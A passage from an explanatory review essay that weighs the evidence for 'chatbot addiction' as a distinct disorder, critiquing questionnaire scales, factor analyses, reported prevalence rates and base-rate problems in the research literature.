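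In *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?*, Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali (2025) argue that ChatGPT attracts users because talking to it feels personally relevant. It gives every query a serious answer, refers back to earlier conversations and helps users feel competent. Users may also form a "pseudosocial bond" with it, which imitates a relationship although only the user can care about the other. Because a chatbot offers comfort with little of the effort or disappointment that friendship can involve, people may come to prefer it over time.

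Yankouskaya and colleagues say that relying on ChatGPT for company does not inherently lead to addiction. They use "addiction" to mean a tendency towards dependent behaviour and set aside formal diagnostic criteria. This weakens their discussion of symptoms. They link tolerance to users becoming so absorbed that they lose track of time, but this is common in any engrossing task and is not a sign of tolerance.

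*Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) reviews 48 articles and makes a more careful case that chatbot use differs from gaming, gambling and social media use in what keeps people going. In its account, gamers pursue achievement, gamblers pursue money and try to win back their losses, and social media users look for approval. Chatbot users get immediate replies that adapt to them personally, which may make chatbots feel more intimate than other technology.

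Vasiliu's explanation is hard to test, though. Vasiliu says a chatbot differs from social media because its feedback is guaranteed, whereas a post may get no likes, but also reports a hypothesis that chatbots are addictive because their replies are unpredictable, which makes each one a small gamble. Both could be true if users can rely on getting a reply but not on getting a good one. But because Vasiliu doesn't say which matters more, the theory can explain compulsive use after the fact whatever the replies are like.

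The review tentatively lists four features for identifying problematic use: loss of control, functional impairment, emotional reliance on the chatbot, and continued use despite known harm. Vasiliu writes that "several" should be present but doesn't say how many. Emotional reliance is the doubtful feature. Doug Kitchen, the Albertan who calls a chatbot his best friend, plainly has it, but he described none of the other three.

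Vasiliu also arranges the problems in a pyramid, with problematic use at the bottom, dependence in the middle and addiction at the top. Each level is supposed to include the one below. But Vasiliu defines problematic use by impairment or distress, and dependence as frequent use with a perceived need, with or without clear impairment. A contented daily user who feels a need for the chatbot could therefore count as dependent without meeting the definition of problematic use.

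Treuer and Incze (2026) suggest in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* that addiction-like involvement with a chatbot could interact with a person's vulnerability to psychosis, without the intoxication a drug would cause.

These authors claim different amounts, and Vasiliu expressly stops short of proposing a disorder. But the argument for a new condition goes roughly like this:

1. Some people lose control of their chatbot use and suffer for it.
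2. Chatbots attract people in a way that other products do not, through personal, humanlike conversation that is always available.
3. When people lose control because of a distinctive attraction, they have a distinctive addiction.
4. So chatbot addiction is a condition of its own.

Critics have concentrated on the evidence for the first premise, but the third is at least as weak. Even a full explanation of what makes chatbots special would not show that they need a separate diagnosis. Slot machines and poker attract people in different ways, yet a person who loses control of either can be diagnosed with gambling disorder. Similarly, the DSM-5 applies one set of criteria to all the drugs it covers, as *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction?* points out.

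The second premise is also hard to reconcile with borrowing the criteria for gaming addiction. If chatbot use closely resembles gaming, those criteria may work well, but there is less need for a new category. If it is very different, researchers have to find out which criteria suit it. *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction?* describes both approaches to behavioural addiction. Researchers can apply the criteria for substance addictions, which makes addictions easy to compare, or they can study each behaviour afresh, which takes longer but may produce fewer false diagnoses.

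### Finding addiction wherever people are keen

The main objection comes from Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*. They counted at least four scales for measuring ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. Set out as premises, and with the third filled in from related work by two of the same authors, the objection is:

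1. To call a behaviour an addiction, researchers need convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment.
2. Research on ChatGPT addiction relies on scales adapted from the criteria for drug and alcohol problems.
3. When researchers apply those criteria to an everyday activity, they also pick up people who are simply keen on it.
4. So a high score does not show addiction, and the existing research does not otherwise supply the evidence that the first premise requires.

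Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues see the idea of chatbot addiction as another in a series of "moral panics" about new technology. They worry that it will lead to normal behaviour being labelled as illness, unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools.

Critics object to what they call the "confirmatory approach", in which a researcher takes the criteria for substance use, replaces the drug with a popular activity, and sends the resulting questionnaire to a few hundred people. Some score highly, and the researcher reports that the new addiction exists. The survey could not have shown that the activity was not an addiction. Vasiliu is more sympathetic to the idea of problematic chatbot use but has the same concern about the chatbot scales, calling it a risk of "conceptual tautology".

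Someone can agree with several items on a questionnaire built from Griffiths' six components without needing treatment. A hypothetical violin student thinks about her playing on the way to school, plays to forget a bad day, wants to practise longer than she did last year, and gets restless on holiday without her instrument. She could agree with the items on salience, mood modification, tolerance and withdrawal.

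Even a scale that misjudges only a minority of keen people can badly distort the result. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 chatbot users have really lost control, and another 150 are merely enthusiastic. A scale that identifies 18 of the 20 but also flags 60 of the enthusiasts would produce 78 "addicts". The survey would report a rate of 7.8% when the true one was 2%, and more than three-quarters of the people it flagged would have no disorder. (These numbers are also invented.)

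The best evidence for the third premise comes from research on social media. In *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use*, Ciudad-Fernández, Billieux and four others analysed questionnaires from 2,761 school students in Valencia and Madrid, whose average age was just under 15. The questionnaires included two popular scales of problematic social media use and measures of depression, anxiety, loneliness, life satisfaction and self-esteem.

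The researchers compared two ways of grouping the answers. One treated all the criteria as signs of a single underlying problem. The other separated "core" criteria (mood modification, relapse, withdrawal and conflict) from "peripheral" ones (salience and tolerance), a distinction from earlier research on computer use and video games. The second grouping fitted the answers better on both scales. Students with higher core scores were more depressed, anxious and lonely, and less satisfied with themselves and their lives. All of these associations were reversed for the peripheral criteria.

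It would be easy to read this as proof that preoccupied teenagers are happier, but the statistics may not mean that. When researchers put both groups of criteria into one model, they are in effect comparing teenagers who have the same core score. With standardised scores, the coefficient linking the peripheral criteria to depression is

$$\beta_P = \frac{\rho_P - r\rho_C}{1 - r^2}$$

Here $\rho_P$ and $\rho_C$ are the correlations of the peripheral and core scores with depression, and $r$ is the correlation between the two scores. If, for example, $\rho_P$ is 0.25, $\rho_C$ is 0.40 and $r$ is 0.80, then $\beta_P$ is about −0.19. It is negative even though preoccupied teenagers in this example are more depressed than average. A result like this would show that preoccupation is no extra cause for concern once we know about conflict and relapse. That would still be a reason not to add all six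 components into a single score.

Earlier studies of social media scales agree only in part. Two found no association between the peripheral criteria, salience and tolerance, and symptoms of mental illness. Another, which also counted mood modification as peripheral, found that peripheral and core criteria had similar associations with stress and anxiety. A fourth classed relapse and withdrawal, along with salience and tolerance, as signs of heavy involvement. Researchers therefore have good reason to doubt that salience and tolerance indicate addiction, but they haven't settled exactly which criteria distinguish enthusiasm from problematic use.

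### What remains of the UBC result

Salience was the most common symptom in the UBC study. If salience is a poor sign of problematic social media use, and the same holds for chatbots, this finding is weak evidence of addiction. But much of the study's evidence doesn't depend on salience. Of the 197 entries that mentioned any symptom, 88 mentioned only other symptoms, and some of the rest also reported conflict, relapse or withdrawal.

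The critique also applies less directly to Reddit posts than to questionnaires. The Spanish students' questionnaire included a question about how often social media had been on their minds during the past year. A happy teenager who runs a popular football account could truthfully answer "very often". The Reddit users in the UBC study mentioned their preoccupation unprompted, in posts about being addicted or fearing that they were, so many of them presumably found it unwelcome. If so, the evidence of a problem is their distress, which researchers would do better to record directly than to infer from how often someone thinks about a chatbot.

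Griffiths' definition of salience includes behaviour as well as thoughts. Someone who has given up football for a chatbot comes closer to meeting the ICD-11 requirement of increasing priority over other interests than someone who is preoccupied with it during practice. The arguments against preoccupation as a criterion don't show that this requirement is a mistake.

Shen and colleagues respond to critics mainly by pointing to the harm that people describe. The UBC study came after Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues published their objection in early 2025, and it provides first-hand reports of three of the four things they asked for. Users described conflict, relapse and withdrawal, which correspond roughly to negative consequences, impaired control and distress. Some of the conflict entries may also amount to the fourth, functional impairment, but nobody assessed how severe the damage was.

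These reports make it hard to argue that chatbot addiction is purely a product of researchers' questionnaires, but they don't show that the questionnaires are valid. A scale meant to identify people with an addiction can mostly pick out enthusiasts even if a few hundred people are in real trouble. Shen and colleagues are more convincing that some people are suffering, and Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues are more convincing that existing research hasn't shown this suffering to be an addiction.

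The UBC researchers also reply that leaving real problems undiagnosed hurts people. This is true, but a missed diagnosis of addiction doesn't always mean missed help. Doctors who assume that nobody can be addicted to a chatbot may not ask why a student stays up until three every morning. If the student is depressed, though, a doctor can treat the depression and discuss the chatbot at the same time. Excessive caution could do the most harm to people who have lost control of their chatbot use and have no other disorder that would bring them to a doctor's attention.

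Vasiliu wants clinicians to look out for loss of control, distress and impairment in people who use chatbots, without treating chatbot addiction as an established disorder. The commentary in Psychiatric Times also argued that it is far too early for new chatbot diagnoses, even though its author considers chatbots dangerous.

### Attachment, dependence and addiction

Part of the dispute comes from loose vocabulary. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, examined 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that researchers often treated reliance, dependence and addiction as the same thing. Most of the studies were about "dependence", and only four were mainly about "addiction". Two studies from 2025 gave contradictory accounts, one describing AI dependency as gaining recognition as a form of behavioural addiction and the other describing dependence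 as generally less severe than addiction.

Dagnino and colleagues sorted the research into three strands: addiction or compulsive use, reliance on AI for thinking, and emotional dependence. A student who cannot write an essay without ChatGPT fits the second strand, and may be glad to close the program once the essay is done. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some measures of AI dependence may not distinguish emotional reliance from this practical kind. The student and a person in love with a companion chatbot could therefore get the same score for different reasons.

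Onour Impram, a clinical psychologist at Marmara University in Istanbul, Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University in Hungary and their colleagues reviewed 12 original studies of people's relationships with robots and chatbots. They concluded that people can form meaningful connections with these machines, but that the studies do not demonstrate either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The review appeared in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, and Dolan (2026) reported on it for the psychology news site PsyPost in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*.

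"Attachment" here has a strict meaning. In attachment theory, which began as an account of the bond between infants and their carers, a person wants to stay close to the attachment figure, turns to it when distressed, uses it as a secure base from which to explore the world, and is upset by separation. Liking a chatbot, using it every day or feeling that someone is there does not meet this definition. One of the 12 studies surveyed students who used Replika. Ninety per cent reported loneliness, and the same share felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. This is evidence that the chatbot comforted them, and perhaps that they turned to it when distressed, but not that it served the other functions of an attachment figure or that they had lost control of their use.

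Attachment and addiction can look alike when the chatbot disappears. Replika's users reacted with grief and anger when the company removed erotic roleplay, and Vasiliu compares this to withdrawal. But people also grieve when they lose someone they love, so the reaction could equally be distress at separation. To tell the two apart, researchers would learn more from what users do away from the chatbot than from how upset they are to lose it. An attachment that provides a secure base should make people more willing to try things, as with the teenagers who rehearsed a difficult conversation with a chatbot before having it with a person, while an addiction should crowd out other activities.

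The review has serious limits. The detailed logs of the original database search no longer exist, so nobody can check which papers the search found or why the researchers rejected some of them. The researchers later checked every included source against published records, removed a dissertation and a healthcare survey, and added a study they had overlooked. This makes it more likely that they described the 12 studies correctly, but it doesn't show that another team would have chosen the same 12. The researchers describe the set as non-exhaustive.

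The review also covers only research from 2010 to 2025, too early to include the UBC study, and two of its 12 studies were preprints. It includes care robots shaped like animals and chatbots with scripted replies, and it is hard to conclude much about modern companion chatbots from these. Its conclusion is best read as a judgement that these 12 studies haven't proved the case for addiction, not as proof that chatbot addiction doesn't exist. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (2026), a systematic review of people's reactions when a companion AI changes or disappears, similarly concludes that the available evidence does not establish emotional dependence on such companions as a clinical disorder.

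### Tests for a new behavioural addiction

Brand et al. proposed three tests for including a behaviour in 6C5Y, ICD-11's residual category. First, several studies, including some of people seeking treatment, should show that the behaviour causes negative consequences and functional impairment. Second, theories of addiction should explain the behaviour better than rival theories do. Third, empirical evidence should support the claim that the behaviour involves the same mechanisms as other addictions.

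Chatbot use doesn't yet pass any of these. Almost all the studies that Dagnino and colleagues collected were surveys, mostly taken at a single point in time, and more than half used college or university students, who are a poor substitute for people who have asked for treatment. The proposed theories describe plausible ways in which someone might become addicted, but few researchers have tested them against other explanations.

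Craving could provide evidence on mechanisms. *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction?* distinguishes craving in addiction from ordinary strong desire. People crave food when they fast and company when they are isolated, and neither is a disorder. In addiction the desire is involuntary and unwanted, takes priority over other rewards and continues after any deprivation has ended. Researchers who questioned gamblers on their phones repeatedly during the day found that they were more likely to gamble in the few hours after their craving rose.

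The same method would suit chatbot users if researchers also asked them how lonely they felt. If a user's urge to open the chatbot vanished after an evening with friends, it would look like an ordinary wish for company. Addiction would be a better explanation if the urge were just as strong after a good evening out and the user opened the chatbot without really wanting to. But neither manual lists craving as a criterion for behavioural addictions, so a positive result would help to meet the third test without establishing a diagnosis.

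Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues took a different route in 2017, in a paper in the journal Addiction that Dolan cites for its insistence on strict criteria. They defined behavioural addiction by persistent behaviour that causes significant distress or harm and impairs a person's functioning, and then listed four situations in which the term should not apply:

- Another disorder, such as depression, explains the behaviour better.
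- The impairment comes from an activity that the person has willingly chosen despite its risks, as in high-level sport.
- The person is intensely involved for a long period, at the expense of other things, but without significant impairment or distress.
- The behaviour is a way of coping.

The third exclusion rules out a diagnosis for Maya, the translator with the fantasy story, even if she spends every evening on it for a year. The second would rule one out for a novelist who neglects friends for months to finish a book with a chatbot's help and thinks it was worth it. The first could apply to some of the roleplayers in the UBC study who were already prone to maladaptive daydreaming, although maladaptive daydreaming is not a recognised disorder either.

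The most contentious of the 2017 exclusions is that using a chatbot to cope can rule out an addiction. The DSM-5 list for gaming counts escapism towards a diagnosis, and Vasiliu's provisional definition counts emotional reliance. Applied strictly to drugs, the exclusion would give absurd results, because many people with alcohol problems began drinking to cope. It would be easier to defend if coping counted against a diagnosis only while the person could still stop, or while their use rose and fell with the trouble that prompted it.

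### A separate disorder, internet use or coping

Even when someone has clearly lost control of their chatbot use and is suffering as a result, there are at least three ways to understand their condition. It may be a disorder of its own, a form of a broader internet-use disorder, or a way of coping with depression or loneliness.

Researchers who favour the broader category can argue that chatbot use is only the latest form of screen use. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) adapted the nine DSM-5 gaming criteria into a scale for generative AI use and concluded that the problem is a subtype of internet gaming disorder, marked by psychological vulnerability and dependence on emotional rewards. But starting from the gaming criteria made a result that looked like gaming disorder more likely. A diagnosis of gaming disorder would also be strange for someone who has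 never played a video game.

Vasiliu places problematic chatbot use within problematic internet use but thinks researchers should study specific behaviours, because people do many different things online. "Chatbot addiction" is also too broad a term, since it would cover all three of the UBC study's types and compulsive sexual use. For sexual use, ICD-11 already includes compulsive sexual behaviour disorder, which might describe some users better than a chatbot-specific diagnosis would.

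On the coping view, people use chatbots mainly in response to something else. Compensatory internet use theory holds that people often go online to escape real problems or to make up for something they lack. *Connecting self-esteem to problematic AI chatbot use* applies this theory to chatbots and explains that, under it, what looks like addiction may be a normal change in how people communicate and entertain themselves. That is reassuring about heavy use, but less so about a student who is failing courses, because coping can itself do damage. A doctor would have to treat both the habit and its cause.

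Asking what happens when circumstances change is more useful for choosing between these explanations than asking which came first. The order is not enough to decide, because depression can lead to drinking that later becomes an addiction and continues after the depression lifts.

| Explanation | If the person loses access to chatbots | If the depression or loneliness lifts |
|---|---|---|
| A disorder of its own | They crave chatbots in particular, and other apps don't satisfy them | They still can't control their chatbot use |
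| A form of internet-use disorder | They lose control of games, videos or social media instead | They still can't control what they do online |
| A way of coping | They look for comfort elsewhere, online or offline | Their use falls without much struggle |

The Reddit accounts fit different rows. The user who left a lonely, stressful job but kept failing to quit Character.AI fits the first or second row better than the third. The teenager who saw no point in roleplaying with a bot after getting a boyfriend fits the third. Roleplayers who successfully switched to writing, drawing or video games are harder to place. Those who now play for an hour and go to bed have probably solved the problem, but those who play until dawn have the same problem with games.

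To get better evidence than anecdotes, researchers would have to recruit people with confirmed impairment and follow them through treatment for depression or a real improvement in their social lives. They would need to record all of the participants' internet use, so that they did not count someone who replaced Character.AI with eight hours of video a day as a success. Different explanations might well fit different users, in which case a single diagnosis of chatbot addiction would group together people who need different treatment.

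## What questionnaires measure and how common the problem is

The available figures for how common chatbot addiction is come from questionnaires, which are quicker and cheaper than recruiting people with confirmed impairment and following them through treatment. Researchers have shown fairly convincingly that the questions in each questionnaire belong together. They have done much less to show that a high score means a disorder, or how high a score would have to be.

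### Nine questions about the past year

Psychologists call a questionnaire of this kind a scale, and its questions or statements items. One of the more carefully built examples is the nine-item Problematic Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Scale (PUGenAIS-9). It covers all generative AI, so a user of image generators could score highly too. Its developers, who describe it in *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder*, started from the nine DSM-5 criteria for internet gaming disorder, interviewed 12 people, held two focus groups and wrote 40 items. They cut these to 31 after surveying 1,508 adults in the United States and China. They then took the strongest item for each criterion and gave those nine to a new sample of 1,426 people.

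The items below are paraphrased, and a higher average means that people agreed more.

| Criterion | What respondents report about the past year | Loading | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation | Finding it hard not to use AI while doing something else | 0.76 | 2.70 |
| Tolerance | Feeling dissatisfied because they wanted more time with it | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| Withdrawal | Feeling insecure without access to it | 0.80 | 2.16 |
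| Persistence | Trying to cut down and failing | 0.83 | 2.21 |
| Escape | Using it to take their mind off problems | 0.66 | 2.51 |
| Problems | Getting distracted from work or study by thoughts of using it | 0.81 | 2.00 |
| Deception | Hiding their use from others | 0.67 | 1.95 |
| Displacement | Neglecting hobbies, sports or other activities for it | 0.77 | 1.82 |
| Conflict | Having serious trouble at school or work from overusing it | 0.66 | 1.60 |

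The loadings come from factor analysis, a method for checking whether items belong together. If people who agree with one item tend to agree with the rest, a single underlying quantity, called a factor, may explain the pattern. An item's loading is its correlation with that factor. When there is only one factor, the model predicts that the correlation between any two items is the product of their loadings:

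$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j$$

Failing to cut down and getting distracted should therefore correlate at about 0.83 × 0.81, or 0.67, and escape and conflict at about 0.44. Researchers compare these predicted correlations with those in people's actual answers, and for PUGenAIS-9 the two sets were close enough to pass the usual tests.

Factor analysis can show that answers to different questions are correlated, but researchers have to decide what the shared factor represents. Nine questions about playing the violin might fit a single factor very well, but that would not show that playing the violin is a disorder.

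People may also agree with several of the nine items for reasons other than addiction. A student may hide his use of AI because his university forbids it. An office worker who loses access an hour before a deadline has good reason to feel insecure. The items on failing to cut down and on serious trouble at school or work are much closer to impaired control and functional impairment, which ICD-11 requires for gaming disorder. But they count no more than the others toward the total score.

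### Reliable scores and valid ones

A scale is reliable if it gives consistent results. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of items, $k$, and with the average correlation between them, $\bar{r}$. In its standardised form it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\bar{r}}$$

Six items with an average correlation of 0.3 have an alpha of 0.72. Twenty items with the same average correlation have an alpha of 0.90, which looks excellent. So a high alpha on a long scale is weak evidence that its items are closely related.

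Giving people the same scale twice is a better check. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Dependency* presents a scale developed in six studies with 1,333 participants from the United States and Singapore. The scale's test–retest reliability was about 0.85, where 1 would be perfect, which is good evidence that it measures something stable. Its three factors are cognitive preoccupation, negative consequences and withdrawal. Impaired control has no factor of its own, so a high total would not by itself show that someone had tried to stop and failed.

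Validity, meaning that a scale measures what its makers say it does, is harder to establish. *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually detailed example. The researchers asked 64 Chinese college students to rate their own dependence on chatbots from 1 to 9, then interviewed the 31 who scored above 7.88. They used the interviews and seven existing questionnaires to write 51 items under eight headings. Two of the headings, virtual intimacy and cognitive outsourcing (leaving one's thinking to the program), were meant to capture what is special about chatbots.

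Chen and colleagues used answers from 547 students to reduce the list to 20 items and four factors, which they named uncontrollability, withdrawal symptoms, mood modification and negative impact. Virtual intimacy was no longer a factor, and cognitive outsourcing became part of negative impact. The researchers had criticised earlier scales for being too much like those for phones and social media, but their own scale also looked rather similar to those.

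The name "uncontrollability" is also misleading. Chen and colleagues explain that this factor combines salience and tolerance and includes frequent use. They also cite research suggesting that salience and tolerance are peripheral rather than core signs of problematic social media use. The correlations in the Chinese samples show a similar pattern. The first three columns come from 687 students and the last two from another 892.

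| Part of the scale | How often they use chatbots | Loneliness | Insecure attachment | Depression | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrollability | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Mood modification | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Withdrawal symptoms | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.41 | −0.11 |
| Negative impact | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.54 | −0.15 |
| Total score | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.43 | −0.05 |

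Students with high scores for uncontrollability and mood modification used chatbots a lot but were only slightly lonelier than others. Students who reported withdrawal and negative impact were clearly lonelier and more depressed, but their chatbot use exceeded their classmates' by a much smaller margin. The total score, which combines the two patterns, had almost no correlation with wellbeing. The researchers' conclusion that dependence predicts lower wellbeing depends on adjusting for age, gender and amount of use.

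Some of the strongest correlations are partly circular, because students were reporting some of the same problems on both questionnaires. Negative impact correlated at 0.78 with difficulties in friendships and 0.79 with difficulties in the family, which is extremely high for psychology. The negative-impact items cover conflict in real-life relationships, and the difficulties questionnaire includes a statement about having less connection with offline friends.

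In a more convincing test of validity, clinicians would interview a few hundred people without knowing their scores and decide who had impaired control and functional impairment. The researchers would then check whether the scale had picked out the same people. Neither Chen and colleagues nor the PUGenAIS-9 team did this. Both compared their scales mainly with other questionnaires.

### Three kinds of trouble under one name

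These problems are common across the field. Dagnino and colleagues searched two databases in July 2025 and selected 37 studies from 1,664 records. Their review distinguished compulsive use, over-reliance on AI for thinking, and emotional dependence. Seventeen of the studies came from China, four from Peru and three from the Philippines. Twenty used college or university students. Nearly all were surveys taken at a single time, so they can show which traits and difficulties go with high scores but not which came first.

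Depression was the most studied correlate of compulsive use. All four studies that looked for a link found one, though its strength varied a good deal. High scorers also tended to be lonelier and more socially anxious, to have lower self-esteem, and to use AI to escape their problems. Younger people and men scored higher in the few studies that compared groups.

People who relied too heavily on AI for thinking tended to have more academic stress, more frustrated psychological needs, such as the need to feel competent, and more trust in AI. In a study of mathematics teachers, those who knew more about AI relied on it more. In experiments, which are rare in this field, students who had worked with AI assistance did notably worse at problem-solving and coding when they lost it. Schools have reason to worry about that, but it isn't a sign of addiction.

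Emotional dependence was correlated with loneliness, social anxiety, an anxious attachment style, and a belief that the chatbot was warm, emotionally intelligent or sentient. Anxiously attached people worry about whether others love them and need a lot of reassurance, so a chatbot that always answers might well appeal to them. But only three of the 37 studies measured emotional dependence itself, and only one of those linked it to anxious attachment.

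The review is most useful for comparing what each study set out to examine with what its questionnaire items covered. The counts below follow Dagnino and colleagues' classification. They omit six studies and include three others twice because those three fit more than one category.

| What researchers set out to examine | Items on compulsive use | Items on over-reliance | Items on emotional dependence | Mixed or unclear items |
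|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction or compulsive use | 7 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Over-reliance for thinking | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Emotional dependence | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Not defined | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Six studies treated the problem as emotional dependence, but four of them measured it with items about compulsive use and only one with items about emotional dependence. A reader who judged the studies by their titles would greatly overestimate how much evidence there is about people's attachment to chatbots.

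One study in the review combined three quite different statements in one scale: that ChatGPT is like an intimate friend, that it is difficult to stop using, and that the respondent always prefers it for finding information. Someone could agree with the last statement because ChatGPT is good at finding information. Another study took seven items from a scale for addiction to fast food.

A scale of "dependence on artificial intelligence", which five of the other studies reused, includes components such as concern about performance, the need to maintain an up-to-date image and fear of becoming obsolete. A translator terrified of losing her job to AI might score highly even if she seldom uses it. Dagnino and colleagues note that one study compared its dependence score with anxiety about AI, although the two sets of items overlapped substantially. Because of that overlap, the two scores were almost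 certain to correlate.

Newer work still mixes different problems in one scale. *Problematic generative AI use and mental health risks among Chinese university students* describes an eight-item scale that covers loss of control, failed attempts to cut down, academic avoidance, reduced independent thinking and emotional dependence, among other things. The scale's alpha was 0.91 despite this mixture.

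Other researchers have started from existing scales and changed the name of the technology. *Initial Psychometric Evaluation of the Problematic Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Scale* adapts a smartphone addiction scale, replacing the phone with AI and adjusting some items for school life. Its developers did not assume that smartphone addiction and problematic AI use were equivalent. *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use* takes six items written for conversational AI and rewords them for generative AI in general. One useful item is about trying without success to cut down.

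This borrowing saves time, and some of the results can still be useful. If a scale includes items on failed attempts to stop and on damage to work or study, researchers could report those answers separately. Dagnino and colleagues recommend that future scales measure the amount of use separately from impairment and distress, so that people who rely on AI without harm aren't counted as cases.

### Depression, loneliness and high scores

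A moderate link between high scores and distress has now appeared with enough different scales that it is unlikely to be due to chance. In the Chinese student sample, the total score had a correlation of 0.43 with depression, which means that it accounts statistically for only about 18% of the differences in depression between students. The correlation with insecure attachment was similar, at 0.39, but Chen and colleagues combined anxious attachment with a tendency to avoid closeness, so it is unclear from their figure which of the two matters.

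In the American and Chinese sample for PUGenAIS-9, loneliness correlated with the score at 0.24, stress at 0.30 and rumination (repeatedly going over one's feelings) at 0.40. People with higher scores tended to have lower self-esteem. The strongest link, 0.52, was with symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Some of that may again be overlap, because the ADHD questionnaire and one of the nine PUGenAIS items both cover distraction. Daily frequency of AI use correlated with the score at only 0.12, which is another reason not to treat heavy use as a measure of problematic use.

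The PUGenAIS-9 paper also used latent profile analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar answers, and found four groups, from minimal to high risk. Average loneliness was about the same in the three lower groups, at 17.2 to 18.8 points, but was 23.5 in the high-risk group. ADHD symptoms and stress were also highest in the high-risk group. These differences are the best evidence in the study that very high scorers differ from people who are merely keen on AI.

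Still, the high-risk group gave high answers to almost everything. Its members were the most likely to say that friends, online media, official announcements and academic articles had shaped their attitude to AI, and they rated themselves highest at critically evaluating what it produces. They may have been more involved with AI in every way. But some people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content, and they would end up in the high-risk group without having any particular problem. The researchers used attention checks to exclude careless respondents, but these checks don't detect a tendency to agree.

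Loneliness also no longer distinguished the groups after the researchers controlled for ADHD symptoms, rumination, stress and other factors. Lonely people may score higher mostly because they are also more distressed in other ways.

### The published rates

Estimates of how common the problem is range from about one in 20 to one in three. Vasiliu gathered the first three figures in the table for a review published in May 2026. The last comes from the second PUGenAIS-9 survey.

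| Sample | Scale | Cut-off | Share counted as having the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,057 Chinese adolescents, first survey | Five items adapted from smartphone addiction | Not stated in Vasiliu's review | 17.1% |
| 3,843 Chinese adolescents, a semester later | The same five items | Not stated in Vasiliu's review | 24.2% |
| 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe | Not stated in Vasiliu's review | Not stated in Vasiliu's review | 32.7% |
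| 1,426 adults in the United States and China | PUGenAIS-9 | None; statistical grouping | 9.8% |

None of these is a sound estimate for a whole country. The PUGenAIS-9 study recruited through the online survey platforms Prolific and Credamo and excluded people who said they never used generative AI, so its figure applies at best to AI users who take online surveys. The Zimbabwean sample is small, and students probably use AI more than older people do. The Chinese sample is the largest but includes only adolescents, and the study appeared in 2024, which is old for research on such a fast-changing technology. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,081 students in five cities and called their level of dependence relatively high, but they compared average scores and did not count how many students had a problem.

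The Zimbabwean figures are also ambiguous. Vasiliu reports that 65.8% had tried and failed to reduce their use, twice the share with "addictive patterns", but it is unclear whether that is a percentage of all 248 students or only of the addicted group. If it covers all the students, many who had failed to cut down did not count as addicted. If it covers only the addicted group, about a third of them reported no failed attempt.

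The 9.8% has a different weakness. The researchers relied on the grouping, rather than copying the DSM-5 rule and counting everyone who agreed with at least five of the nine items. They reported that the high-risk group made up 5–10% of participants across their two surveys. But the four groups had much the same pattern of symptoms and differed mainly in how high they scored. If the same method divided adults into four groups by height and weight, one group would always be the largest in build, but the number of people in it wouldn't show how many had a growth disorder.

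It is also unclear whether the scale works the same way in both countries. Of the 140 people in the high-risk group, 109 were American. The group included 15% of the American participants and 4% of the Chinese. The problem may be more than three times as common in the United States, or Americans and Chinese people may answer such questions differently. The researchers tested for the second possibility and found that scores from the two countries were only partly comparable, although their abstract says the tests confirmed the scale's stability across nationality.

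They also note that their 5–10% is similar to the rates in studies of gaming, and take this as a sign that a substantial group is at risk. But the gaming estimates they cite are 3% worldwide and 12% in East Asia, a range so wide that a new scale could easily produce a similar figure by chance.

Studies are also hard to compare because they use different scales. Vasiliu found at least seven scales for problematic chatbot use and few attempts to test them against each other. Score ranges can also be misreported. Vasiliu writes that totals on one ChatGPT scale run from 11 to 55, but it has 11 items scored from 1 to 4, so the highest possible total is 44. A cut-off based on the published range would be in the wrong place.

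### How a good test can give a bad headline

Suppose researchers had a cut-off score validated against clinical interviews. Two figures would describe how well it works. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Suppose both are 90%, and 1% of chatbot users have the condition. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.

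| Among 10,000 users | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Don't have it | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

The test flags 1,080 people, but only 90 of them, about 8%, have the condition. A newspaper that honestly reported the raw result would say that more than one in ten users was addicted, when the true figure was one in 100. People without the condition outnumber those with it by 99 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false positives than real cases.

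If researchers knew a test's sensitivity and specificity, they could correct for this:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If sensitivity and specificity were both 90%, the 17.1% found among the Chinese adolescents would imply a true rate of about 9%. If specificity were 98% instead, the true rate would be about 17%. At 90% specificity, a survey would find a rate of 10% even if nobody had the condition.

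That doesn't mean the true rate is zero. It means that a rate of 5% or 10% says little until someone has measured how often the scale flags people who are fine, and this takes clinical interviews. (An insensitive scale could also miss real cases, and people who have lost control may be less inclined to fill in surveys, so the errors don't all run in one direction.)

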